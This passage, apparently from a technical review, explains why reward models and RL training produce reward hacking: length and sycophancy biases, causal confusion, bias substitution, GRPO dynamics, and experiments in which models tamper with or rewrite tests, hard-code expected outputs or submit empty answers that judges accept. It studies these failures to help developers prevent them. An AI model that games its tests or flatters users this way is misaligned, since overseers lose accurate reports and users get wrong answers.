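At β = 1 the policy matches the judges' 60 percent, and stronger optimisation pushes it higher. Developers can also use *best-of-N*, which samples N answers and keeps the one with the highest score, so only the order of the scores matters. With four samples, the chance of getting at least one long answer is 94 percent, and a long answer always scores higher than a short one. The result would be the same even if the judges had preferred longer answers only 51 percent of the time.

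More generally, Shapira and colleagues prove that weak optimisation makes a behaviour more common if answers with it have a higher average score. A behaviour can win most comparisons without meeting this condition. Suppose agreeing with the user beats correcting them 60 percent of the time in nine tenths of comparisons, but only 1 percent of the time in the remaining tenth, where agreement is perhaps dangerous. Agreement wins 54 percent of comparisons overall, but its average log-odds of winning are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so weak optimisation makes it slightly rarer.

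To see how often real reward models favour agreement, the researchers used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user, then scored them with public reward models. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on 30 to 40 percent of the prompts. As the theory predicts, increasing N in best-of-N made agreement more common on those prompts and rarer on the others. The researchers suspect that the bias is stronger when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person may hold the false belief, but they haven't tested this.

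### Causal confusion

Reward models can also learn the wrong cue from error-free judgments. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) gave an early systematic demonstration of this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. *Causal confusion* means treating something that merely accompanies good outcomes as if it caused them. In the Reacher task, an arm has to touch a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

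The preferences came from a program that compared pairs of robot movements using the true reward. The researchers trained a small network on 52,326 of these comparisons, then trained a policy on the network's scores.

| Task | Reward model's accuracy on new pairs | Success of policy trained on learned reward | Success of policy trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | 10% | 83% |
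| Feeding | 97.6% | 60% | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | 1% | 97% |

The learned rewards scored the failing policies higher than the successful ones, so the problem was in the rewards, not the reinforcement learning. In Reacher, the arm folded up and spun because fast movement was slightly correlated with high reward in the training data. In Feeding, the spoon almost always approached from the front, so "further towards the back of the head" and "closer to the mouth" fitted the data about equally well. The robot learned to move the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head.

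Tien and colleagues then removed *distractors*, inputs such as joint speed that have no effect on the true reward. This greatly improved the Reacher policy, and each further removal helped by a similar amount. Removing distractors didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading input was the spoon's position relative to the mouth. That input does affect the true reward, so they couldn't remove it.

Increasing the size of the reward model steadily improved the policy only in Feeding with the largest data set. In one comparison, a larger network matched the true reward more closely than a smaller one on the training data, but less closely in the situations that the policy reached.

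Noisy preferences made policies much worse even when the reward model's accuracy on the usual tests stayed high, sometimes as high as with perfect labels. In one set of experiments, fewer than 3 percent of the labels were wrong, but adding more of this data made the policy worse. Noise and distractors together were especially harmful. Random errors did less lasting harm in Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, perhaps because the grader checked every new answer against the truth, whereas a learned reward has to extrapolate to behaviour outside its training data.

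In Itch Scratching, adding an input that directly indicated whether the robot had scratched successfully helped a lot. The network could in principle have worked this out from its other inputs, but more data and a larger network had not been enough. This fits the evidence that a network may ignore a perfectly predictive feature if it is hard to extract. A pretrained reward model starts with many more useful features than these small networks did, but correctness may still be hard for it to detect.

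### People and reward models compared

A reward model that favours an artifact may be reproducing a human preference or exaggerating it. Researchers can check by comparing the artifact's strength in human judgments with its strength in the trained model, but simply counting how often each favours the artifact can mislead. If people prefer the longer of two otherwise equal answers 60 percent of the time, a model that reproduces this preference perfectly will still score the longer answer higher in every such pair. The model can therefore favour longer answers more often than people do even if its predicted probabilities are right.

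Length is the artifact that has been documented the longest. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2024) found strong length effects in reward models and in the policies trained on them. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives that study's correlations between reward and length as 0.55 to 0.72 on three data sets. It also reports that always choosing the longer answer matches about 57 percent of people's choices in Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between two models' answers. People's preference for longer answers is therefore modest, and some of it probably reflects useful detail.

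Newer reward models can instead be biased against long answers. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics, comparing wrong answers with correct ones that were either concise (171 words on average) or padded (477 words). An older model favoured the padded answers. Several newer ones, whose developers had tried to remove the length preference from the training data, penalised padding so much that they sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded correct one.

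*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* compares people and reward models more directly, using answers altered to strengthen one of five features: length, lists, jargon, flattery or vagueness. It correlates each feature with the choices of human judges and of reward models. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models. A model that only copied human judgments would not normally turn a slight dislike into a clear preference.

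The results differed by feature:

- **Lists** were popular with people too. When only one of two answers in the reward models' training data had a list, people had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. On the rewritten pairs, reward models disagreed with the human majority only about 15 percent of the time.
- **Jargon** had a much smaller advantage in the training data, where people chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time. The reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the rewritten pairs. Some of this gap may be due to the judges, who liked jargon less than the people who had labelled the training data.
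- **Vagueness** also produced disagreement on more than half of the pairs. Here the correlation with human choices was about the same in the training data and the new judgments, so a change of judges is a less likely explanation.
- **Flattery** was about as popular with reward models as with people, so there was no overall amplification. But the two disagreed on about 40 percent of individual pairs, not much less than the 50 percent expected if both chose at random. General-purpose language models that the researchers used as judges chose the flattering answer 75 to 85 percent of the time, compared with about 50 percent for people.

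These figures come from 100 questions per feature and four reward models trained on the same data, so they may not hold for other reward models.

Fein and colleagues found further biases. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to correct answers lowered the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percent. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the models scored agreement higher in 24 to 63 percent of cases, even on questions where they otherwise gave the right answer the highest score. Rewards were also weakly correlated with how closely an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. Human raters also tend to dislike expressions of uncertainty, according to work reviewed by Lamparth and colleagues, so the bias against hedging probably begins in the human data. Because Fein and colleagues didn't test people on the same pairs, it isn't clear how much reward models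 add to it.

### When one correction strengthens another artifact

Developers can try to correct a reward model once they have found an artifact. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added training pairs in which the rejected answer was rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. The reward models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4 to 32.5 percent, with the largest gains for vagueness and jargon. But disagreement rose by almost 5 points for lists and 4 for flattery. The models had not favoured these features more than people did, so the correction went too far.

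Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's activations. They took the average difference between its activations for padded and concise answers, which gives a direction **p** of length 1, and removed that direction from each activation **h**:

**h** − (**p** · **h**)**p**

In the older model, this edit cut the correlation between reward and length on a general benchmark from 0.61 to 0.07. Similar edits reduced the biases against hedging and towards particular answer positions, with little loss of overall accuracy. They didn't work for sycophancy, because reducing agreement with users who were wrong also reduced agreement with users who were right.

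A correction can remove the artifact it targets and still make another one worse, which Lamparth and colleagues call *reward bias substitution*. In the simplest version of their theory, the reward is a weighted sum of normally distributed features. Optimisation changes a feature's average in proportion to the sum of its covariances with all the rewarded features, each multiplied by that rewarded feature's weight. A feature can therefore increase because it is rewarded directly or because it tends to occur with another feature that is rewarded.

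For example, suppose the reward weights length, confidence and correctness at 1 each. The starting model's longer answers tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and more often correct (+0.5), while confidence and correctness are uncorrelated. The table shows how far training moves each feature, in standard deviations, before and after the developers remove the reward for length.

| Feature | Length rewarded | Length not rewarded |
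|---|---|---|
| Length | +1.0 | 0 |
| Confidence | +0.5 | +1.0 |
| Correctness | +1.5 | +1.0 |

The correction works as intended on length, but confidence increases twice as much as before, even though the weight on confidence hasn't changed. Long answers contain more hedging, so rewarding length had been holding confidence down. Correctness also improves less than before, because longer answers were more often correct. If length had been unrelated to confidence and correctness in the starting model's answers, the correction would not have affected either.

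Lamparth and colleagues tested this by training Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with reinforcement learning, using one of the newer reward models and a penalty on every token. They repeated the training four times at each of three penalty strengths.

| | No penalty | Medium penalty | Strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Accuracy on open-ended trivia | 56% | 52% | 41% |
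| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Without the penalty, confidence and trivia accuracy stayed close to the starting model's, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the changes. It is less clear that confidence explains the 15-point drop in trivia accuracy, because stated confidence rose only slightly. The researchers didn't check directly whether the reward for confident answers drove the shift, and they used only one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts.

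### Testing a correction

Testing a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers, as developers often do, can't reveal substitution. Lamparth and colleagues prove that the same reward model and correction can lead to four different outcomes, depending on the starting policy: a clean success, a success with side effects, a substitution, or a plain loss of quality. The scores on the fixed answers are identical in all four cases, so no benchmark based on those answers can distinguish the outcomes, even if it includes each answer's true quality.

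They therefore propose optimising a policy against the corrected reward, with best-of-N or a short run of reinforcement learning, and measuring its answers. They recommend using at least two starting policies and reporting length, confidence and sycophancy as well as correctness. They prove that comparing policies trained before and after the correction is enough to distinguish the four outcomes if developers can measure true quality and all the relevant artifacts.

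They applied part of this test to two published corrections for length, using five reward models and best-of-64. The first, by Huang and colleagues, estimates how reward varies with length across all prompts and subtracts that trend. On a set of general prompts, it reduced the average size of the correlation between reward and length from 0.32 to 0.04. But best-of-N only compares answers to the *same* prompt, and within a prompt the average size of the correlation rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. With one reward model, the correction lowered the accuracy of the chosen answers to math questions from 71.5 to 67.9 percent.

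The second was Fein and colleagues' edit to the activations. On the general prompts, it weakened the link with length within each prompt for all five reward models. In an automatic comparison that adjusts for length, the chosen answers improved for four models and got worse for one. This is a better result, though Lamparth and Fein co-wrote both papers. Neither test measured side effects such as confidence. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published corrections and found none that reported enough evidence to rule out substitution.

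### Knowing the artifacts in advance

All these corrections require developers to name the artifact first, and many also require a way to measure it. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), for example, uses a separate formula for each bias. It counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers, and calculates the share of an answer's words that also appear in the question.

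Such formulas are easy to write for formatting but not for sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that would stop optimisation from increasing agreement with false beliefs, but using it requires a reliable detector of agreement. A user may only imply a belief, and an answer can support it through selective framing without openly agreeing. A policy trained against an imperfect detector may learn to exploit its mistakes.

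Developers also have to decide how much of a feature is an artifact. Some long answers are better because they contain more information, and some users deserve agreement because they are right. Removing a feature entirely also removes its useful part. In Tien and colleagues' Feeding task, for instance, the robot needed the spoon's position to do the task.

Automated searches can find some artifacts that nobody thought to list. Lamparth and colleagues describe an independent audit of the reward model they had used in their training experiment. The audit rewrote answers to add one property at a time without changing their length. Of the 17 properties tested, the reward model favoured 10 that a stronger language model judged to make the answers worse. These included triple spaces between words and an invented quotation from a named official.

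## How reinforcement learning chooses between two rewarded behaviours

Reinforcement learning can only reinforce behaviour that the policy produces, whereas supervised training uses examples that developers supply. A reward model may score invented quotations highly, but this won't affect a policy that never writes any.

### Why rare behaviours grow slowly

Suppose a policy has two ways of responding to a programming task. With probability p it follows the artifact, for example by writing a program that passes weak tests without solving the task, and with probability 1 − p it tries to solve the task as intended. The *reward gap*, g, is the average reward for following the artifact minus the average reward for trying to solve the task.

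An answer's *advantage* is how far its reward lies above the policy's current average. It comes to (1 − p)g for the artifact and −pg for the intended behaviour. Training changes the artifact's *logit*, its log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)). A small increase in the logit raises the log-probability of an artifact answer at a rate of 1 − p, and changes that of an intended answer at a rate of −p. The standard update multiplies each rate by the advantage. Averaged over the answers the policy samples, the push on the logit is

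p × (1 − p)g × (1 − p) + (1 − p) × (−pg) × (−p) = p(1 − p)g

With a gap of 0.5, the push is about 0.005 if the artifact appears in 1 percent of answers and 0.125 if it appears in half of them, so the behaviour grows 25 times as fast in the second case. Under this formula, a behaviour that starts at 1 percent takes about eight times as long to reach 50 percent as one that starts at 10 percent. Supervised training has no such delay, because fine-tuning the model on an example of the 1 percent behaviour gives that behaviour's logit a push of 1 − p, or 0.99.

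The push is just as weak when p is 99 percent. If developers then fix the grader so that the gap becomes −0.5, the policy will at first move away from the artifact as slowly as it began moving toward it.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derive the same factor for correct and incorrect answers. They also point out that if a behaviour's probability is exactly zero, it can never grow. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python using corrupted rewards. As the formula predicts, accuracy rose when correct programs were more likely than wrong ones to earn reward, and fell when they were less likely.

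Many recent studies use an algorithm called *GRPO* (group relative policy optimisation). It samples a group of answers to the same prompt, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and usually divides by the group's standard deviation. A group in which every answer earns the same reward teaches the policy nothing. *CoScale-RL* (2026) gives the chance that a group of N answers contains both successes and failures as

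1 − pᴺ − (1 − p)ᴺ

where p is now the chance that an answer earns reward. If only the artifact earns reward and it appears in 1 percent of answers, about 8 percent of groups of 8 contain any signal, compared with 47 percent of groups of 64.

### When both behaviours earn the same reward

If the two behaviours earn the same reward, g is zero and training favours neither. The policy then keeps its existing mixture of the two, apart from random drift. That mixture depends on the policy's history, particularly on which behaviour earned reward earlier.

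Suppose the artifact appears in 1 percent of answers and always earns a reward of 1. Honest attempts succeed half the time at first, then improve steadily until they always succeed. The gap g therefore shrinks from 0.5 to zero. The table shows where the policy ends up if each training step adds p(1 − p)g to the logit.

| Steps until honest attempts always succeed | Final share of artifact answers |
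|---|---|
| 100 | 1.3% |
| 400 | 16% |
| 1,000 | 99% |

All three rows have the same starting policy and final rewards. The example understates the effect, because a policy that mostly follows the artifact makes fewer honest attempts and so has fewer chances to improve at them.

This applies only when the two behaviours produce different answers. When a single answer is both long and correct, reinforcing it strengthens both cues at once. Which cue the model learns then depends on how noisy and how learnable each one is.

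Policies also produce answers that earn nothing, and these failures can make training favour one rewarded behaviour over another. Suppose 30 percent of answers follow the artifact, 10 percent are honest successes and 60 percent fail. The average reward is 0.4, so each successful answer has an advantage of 0.6. The artifact's logit grows by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, and the honest success's by 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06. Training therefore widens the artifact's lead, even though both behaviours earn the same reward. Rad and colleagues prove that in their model of GRPO, the rewarded behaviour most common at the start eventually displaces all the others.

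*The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off* (2026) reaches a different result for the same algorithm. In its analysis, GRPO preserves the ratio between two equally correct answers, although random sampling can still make one disappear. The more common answer displaces the other only under STaR, a method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful answers.

Results from actual training are closer to the winner-takes-all prediction. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) found that GRPO rarely reinforced low-probability correct solutions, and suggests that the optimiser was responsible, since the objective itself doesn't favour common solutions. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) also describes a collapse towards the dominant correct solution. The reward determines how often the policy should succeed, but not how it should divide its successes among different solutions.

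### Why a reward's effect depends on the starting policy

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) extends this reasoning to rewards that are only partly wrong. In the paper's simplest case, where answers share no features, each answer's logit grows in proportion to its probability times its advantage.

An artifact can therefore stay more probable than the intended behaviour for a long time, even if the grader scores the intended behaviour higher. Suppose the intended answer has a probability of 1 percent and gets a reward of 1, an artifact has a probability of 20 percent and gets 0.8, and everything else gets −1. The average reward is −0.62. The artifact's logit grows by 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 and the intended answer's by 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, so the artifact's logit grows more than 17 times as fast. Once the artifact makes up nearly all the answers, the average reward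 is close to 0.8, so the intended answer's advantage is only about 0.2, and its probability is also small.

Shang and colleagues prove that the resulting delay can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is rare enough at the start. A grader that gave the mediocre answer the lowest score would be less accurate but could teach the policy faster. They also prove that wrong rewards for very improbable answers make almost no difference over a fixed amount of training. The limit in the proof on how probable these answers can be falls exponentially as training gets longer. The theory assumes one prompt, exact gradients and a simple type of policy.

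They also tested the idea by training Qwen3-1.7B with GRPO to follow two instructions at once. One reward gave half a point for each instruction followed, and the other gave a point only for following both. When the model initially followed one instruction much more often than the other, it could learn only the easier one with partial credit but both with the all-or-nothing reward. When it initially followed both about equally often, both rewards tended to work. Exceptions included cases where the model quickly learned both instructions with partial credit despite an unequal start.

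This is another reason to test a reward model together with the policy it will train. Shang and colleagues trained four language models against 13 reward models and checked whether a reward model's accuracy at ranking answers predicted how much the language model improved. Accuracy was usually a better predictor when they ignored mistakes about answers that scored below the policy's average, since training wouldn't reinforce those answers. But the correlation was still below 0.4, and in some settings it was negative. Giving less weight to improbable answers did not consistently help.

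### Planted keywords

*Reward hacking* means getting high reward without doing the intended task. In *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (May 2026), the AI company Prime Intellect studied how it begins by giving Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, extra reward for using one arbitrarily chosen word. The prompt never mentioned the word. Each run lasted 100 steps, with 128 answers per step.

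In one set of runs, the model wrote stories about an ancient forest, and each run rewarded a different word.

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | More than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| Whisper | 83.59% | 0 |

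Rarer words took longer, but even "Tuesday" was spreading quickly by the end. In a typical run, the word hardly appeared for a long time, then rose to about half the answers within roughly 20 steps. The formula predicts this shape, because the push grows as the behaviour becomes more common. But the differences between words were often smaller than it predicts. "Midnight" was five times as rare as "forgotten" but took less than twice as long.

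All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, which suggests that "Tuesday", "copper" and "ocean" appeared in one, two and three stories out of 640. These counts are too small to be sure of the words' true order. A word with a frequency of 0.16 percent would initially appear about once every five training steps.

Prime Intellect concluded that rarity only delays this kind of reward hacking. But Shang and colleagues' result about improbable answers implies that the delay can last longer than a training run.

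Rewarding one word also changed how often the model used others. When the model learned to include "Tuesday", "iron" became 20 percentage points more common and "seven" 12 points, while "crystal" and "lantern" became rarer. The model seems to have moved from fairy tales to adventure stories, where a day of the week fits better. Rewarding "copper" had almost no such effect, probably because copper-coloured leaves fit easily into a story about a forest.

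### Frequency multiplied by acceptance

The keyword experiments gave every planted word the same reward. Real graders have several weaknesses at once, and some can be exploited more reliably than others. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) tested whether it is possible to predict which weakness a policy will exploit first. They used mathematics problems graded by language models, which sometimes accepted answers that contained no mathematics.

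One study measured how often the starting policy produced each of 14 kinds of empty answer and how often the judge accepted each kind. It defines *exposure* as the expected number of accepted exploits per step, which is the product of these two rates and the number of answers per step. With 256 answers per step, a pattern that the policy writes 1 percent of the time and the judge accepts 90 percent of the time has an exposure of 2.3. A pattern written 4 percent of the time and accepted 60 percent of the time has an exposure of 6.1, so the policy should learn it first, even though the judge rejects it more often.

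The study's 36 main runs trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with seven judges. Exploitation took hold in 12 runs, and the first pattern to take hold was always the one with the highest exposure. It was the pattern the judge accepted most often in only 6 of those 12 runs, and the one the policy produced most often in only 2. The time until exploitation was roughly inversely proportional to exposure.

Exposure did not predict what happened afterwards. Later in several runs, the first exploit was replaced by a second pattern that the judge accepted more often. Once the first exploit makes up most of a group, the group's average reward is close to that exploit's acceptance rate. Only a pattern with a higher acceptance rate then has a positive advantage, provided that the policy still produces it sometimes.

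The researchers had to add examples of the patterns to the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning. In the original policy, only 19 of 174,760 answers (about 0.01 percent) fell into any of the 14 categories, and the runs without added examples showed no exploitation within 300 steps. A flaw in a grader can therefore go unexploited throughout an ordinary run. This is consistent with the keyword result, because the patterns were far rarer than "Tuesday".

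### Predicting when exploitation takes over

*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) found that measuring how often a policy exploits its grader before training is not enough on its own to estimate the risk, although both sets of results suggest that it could be. The study covered 325 training runs on programming problems, with 33 combinations of model and training settings. Each grader had one of two weaknesses: the model could either tamper with the tests or earn full reward by satisfying only the examples in the prompt.

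The *onset* of reward hacking is defined here as the first step at which at least half the answers exploit the weakness. A policy with a higher initial rate of hacking sometimes took much longer to reach onset than one with a lower rate. The same starting policy also reached onset at very different times depending on the learning rate, the order of the prompts and the number of answers per prompt.

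Sampling more answers per prompt could make onset earlier. Deng and colleagues compared settings with 16 to 64 answers, and suggest that larger groups make the policy more likely to discover a rare exploit. Ordering the prompts from easy to hard, a common practice, also led to earlier onset than many of the alternatives.

These results are compatible with the earlier ones because they come from different comparisons. Lyu and colleagues compared patterns within the same run, where the prompts, the learning rate and the success rate of honest attempts were the same for every pattern. Across runs, those things can vary and outweigh a difference in initial frequency. The initial frequency can also include attempts that don't work. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained two small models that often tried to rewrite the tests from the first step, but their programs usually failed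 the rewritten tests too. The models stopped hacking for a while, then started again, this time rewriting the tests so that any program would pass.

Deng and colleagues built a simulator to predict onset with far less compute than training a model requires. For each prompt, it tracks only the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else. At every step it samples answers from these probabilities, computes their advantages and updates the probabilities. Reinforcing an answer to one prompt can also change the probabilities for other prompts, and the simulator learns the strength of these effects from earlier training runs.

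The researchers fitted it to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight settings. Its predictions of the median onset were off by 11.3 percent on average. Predictions based on five real runs with the same settings were off by 23.5 percent, because onset varies so much between repeated runs. The correlation between the predicted and actual ranking of the settings was 0.85, compared with 0.67 for the predictions based on real runs.

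Both methods had an error of exactly zero in one of the eight settings, probably because its runs never reached onset. The researchers counted the last step of such runs as the onset. Without that setting, the simulator's average error would be about 12.9 percent.

The researchers also used the simulator to select four prompt orders that it predicted would delay hacking, then tested them in real training. Hacking began 96.6 percent later on average than with four standard orders, and the share of correct, honest answers before it began was slightly higher. But the method needs earlier runs on the same set of prompts and a reliable detector for the exploit, so developers can't use it to find weaknesses they don't already know about.

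It did show that an initially rare exploit can overtake a more common one. When the weak grader checked only the visible examples, ordinary faulty programs that happened to pass were fairly common at the start. Programs that hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but they eventually dominated.

### Hard tasks and easy tasks

The difficulty of the task affects the reward gap. Suppose the reward is all-or-nothing, the grader accepts an exploit with probability a, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability s. The gap is then a − s. With GRPO and a large group, the push on the exploit's logit is approximately

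p(1 − p)(a − s) / √(q(1 − q))

where q is the share of all answers that earn reward. The table uses an exploit that appears in 1 percent of answers and that the grader accepts 60 percent of the time.

| Honest attempts that succeed | Push on the exploit's logit |
|---|---|
| 2% | +0.036 |
| 20% | +0.010 |
| 60% | 0 |
| 90% | −0.010 |

Harder tasks should therefore encourage exploitation. The effect is especially strong on very hard tasks, because dividing by the standard deviation gives a large advantage to the only successful answer in a group.

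Lyu and colleagues found this pattern. They trained on hard problems, which the starting policy solved once or twice in eight attempts, and on easy ones, which it solved five to seven times. Exploitation took hold in 12 of the 21 hard-problem runs whose fine-tuning data included added exploits, and in none of the easy-problem runs. In the first few steps, an accepted exploit on a hard problem had about 2.6 times the advantage of one on an easy problem. The hard and easy problems partly came from different sources, which may have contributed to the difference.

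Wu and Tang changed the supply of honest reward more directly. On medium and hard programming problems, both of their models ended up hacking. On easy and medium problems, the stronger model, Phi-4-mini, kept solving the tasks honestly, while Llama-3.2-3B still turned to hacking. They then limited how many correct answers could influence each update, testing limits from 50 down to 10. Both models started hacking earlier when the limit was lower. Since the limit didn't change the problems themselves, this is good evidence that scarce honest reward leads to hacking. *Countdown-Code* (2026) similarly found that cheating began when true performance levelled off or fell.

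Prime Intellect's results were different, because very easy tasks also led to faster hacking. In these runs, the model wrote short texts that had to satisfy several rules, such as a fixed number of sentences. The total reward was

(1 − w) × task reward + w × keyword reward

where w is the weight on the hidden keyword. The researchers kept the prompt the same and changed how they scored the rules.

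| How the rules were scored | Task reward during training | Steps until half the answers had the keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Every rule required at once | Near 0 throughout | 38 |
| Only the easiest rule counted | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Any one rule was enough | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all rules | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven rules | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

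The keyword took over most slowly in the two settings where the model could gradually improve at the task. Prime Intellect explains this as competition between the two rewards, in which the hidden reward has the most influence when the model can learn little from the task reward.

The difference from the other experiments probably comes from how the rewards combine. In Lyu and colleagues' setting, an exploit replaces an honest answer and can earn no more than a correct one, so cheating gains nothing when the task is easy. The keyword adds to the reward for the answer, so using it still earns more even when the task is easy enough for the model to do perfectly.

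Dividing by the standard deviation would make this worse. Suppose w is 0.1 and the keyword appears in 1 percent of answers. If differences in task performance give the total reward a standard deviation of about 0.2, the push on the keyword is about 0.005. If every answer gets the same task reward, only the keyword makes the total reward vary, and the push rises 20-fold to about 0.1. The size of w then no longer matters, so even a tiny unintended bonus could shape the policy.

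An attempt to block the keyword increased hacking, as making the task too hard had done. The researchers added a rule that any answer containing the keyword would violate, but the rule was hard to follow even without the keyword, so it limited how much task reward the model could earn.

These results come from one small model, an arbitrary keyword and a bonus that doesn't interfere much with the task. Prime Intellect also gives only one figure for each setting. Repeated runs varied considerably in Deng and colleagues' data, so the difference between 51 and 58 steps may be chance, but the difference between 38 and 77 is more convincing. Length, flattery and confident wording are perhaps more like the keyword than like cheating on a test, because they too can earn extra reward for an answer that is already correct.

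Difficulty also changes as the policy learns. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (Nguyen, Nguyen et al., 2026) found that training on a mixture of problems mostly improved performance on the ones the model could already handle. Hard problems would then keep a large reward gap the longest. This may be why an easy-to-hard order led to earlier hacking, since it concentrates the hard problems late in training. Deng and colleagues offer a similar explanation but didn't test it separately.

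A very hard or very easy task may provide no training signal for honest solutions. *Unlocking the Unsolvable* (2026) found that a small model failed all 64 attempts at about 7 percent of a set of competition problems, and that such problems contributed almost nothing to training with GRPO. If the grader has a weakness, exploiting it may be the only thing a model can learn from such a problem. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) describes the opposite extreme, where a model succeeds so often that it has too few failures to learn from.

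Training on hard problems may encourage unintended behaviours other than cheating, such as wordiness. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) trained models on single problems and examined which internal features became stronger. Hard problems mostly strengthened features associated with wordy connecting text, while medium ones strengthened features more closely related to solving the problem. This could help explain why answers became longer during training on hard problems.

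Models that have finished training also hack more when a task is hard. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) gave five models three puzzle games with deliberate weaknesses, each at five levels of difficulty. In most models and games, the share of attempts that used a weakness rose with difficulty. The models were not trained during the experiment, so neither sampling frequency nor the reward gap can directly explain the increase. The models may have learned in earlier training to look for another way when honest attempts fail, or harder games may give them more time to come across the weakness.

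*Breaking Bad* (Fischl-Lanzoni, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) gives some support to the idea that failure itself prompts hacking. It uses everyday stories without any cheating to identify a direction in three models' activations that represents a task going badly. On difficult or impossible programming tasks, activity along this direction rose in the turns before a hack. Reducing this activity moderately made Qwen3.6-27B cheat less, but reducing it further made the model interpret failed tests as passed. In GPT-OSS-20B, the activity distinguished hacking from honest success but not from honest failure, so it may only show that the task is going badly.

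## How the mix of training data changes which cue is learned

Developers have limited control over which behaviours a policy tries, but they choose its training data. If the correct answers in that data are always the long ones, the obvious remedy is to add conflict cases, such as short correct answers and long wrong ones. How well this works depends on the number and kind of conflict cases, and on whether they are labelled correctly.

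### What a conflict case does to the loss

Suppose a reward model learns from 1,000 pairs of answers. Each pair has exactly one correct answer, which the judge always prefers. The correct answer is the longer one in ordinary pairs and the shorter one in conflict pairs. With the logistic loss, each pair changes the model's weights in proportion to 1 / (1 + e^m), where the margin m is the preferred answer's score minus the other answer's score. Both kinds of pair raise the weight on correctness, but ordinary pairs raise the weight on length while conflict pairs lower it.

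The table shows the sum of these pushes at the start of training and once the model scores the longer answer 4 points higher.

| Margin from length | Conflict pairs in 1,000 | Push on length | Push on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 500 | 500 |
| 0 | 10 | 490 | 500 |
| 4 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| 4 | 10 | 8 | 28 |

Ten conflict pairs make almost no difference at first. Once the model relies on length, the same ten pairs more than halve the push towards length and increase the push towards correctness by about half. At a margin of 4, one conflict pair offsets about 55 ordinary ones, because ordinary pairs have almost no effect by then.

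### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues ran the best-known experiment on adding conflict cases in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They trained agents to play CoinRun, a platform game in which the agent starts at the left of each level, has to avoid enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward of 10 for reaching a coin. In the standard training levels the coin is always at the right-hand end, so getting the coin and running to the right earn the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

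They then trained a series of agents with the coin placed at random in some levels. Placing it at random in just 2 percent of levels greatly reduced how often agents ran past it, and doing so in more levels reduced this further.

An agent that ignores the coin will still bump into it fairly often, so a high score in this test doesn't by itself show that the agent was pursuing the coin. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a standard agent got the moved coin in 59.13 percent of 50,000 test levels, but a baseline agent got it 55.50 percent of the time, and the small difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A level with the coin on the agent's usual path isn't really a conflict case, since an agent following either rule would collect it. Langosco and colleagues dealt with this by calculating how often an agent would hit an invisible coin.

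An agent can learn to go for the coin even if the moved coins in training are closer to the usual place than those in the test. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread evenly over the rightmost fifth of the level, and the agent learned to collect coins anywhere.

Varying the training data helped less in a maze experiment by Langosco and colleagues. They trained an agent, playing a mouse, to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner. When they moved the cheese in the test, the mouse still went to the corner. The researchers then placed the cheese at random within a region around the corner and made this region larger from one training run to the next. The agents improved, but they kept using location as a cue until the region was quite large. One possible reason is that a mouse that heads for the corner first still passes close to the cheese, so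 it loses little reward by following the wrong cue even when the two cues conflict.

The proportions of objects *within* a level can also matter. In another of their games, agents collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. The training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so agents never encountered a useless key. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, agents routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

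### Whether the number or the share matters

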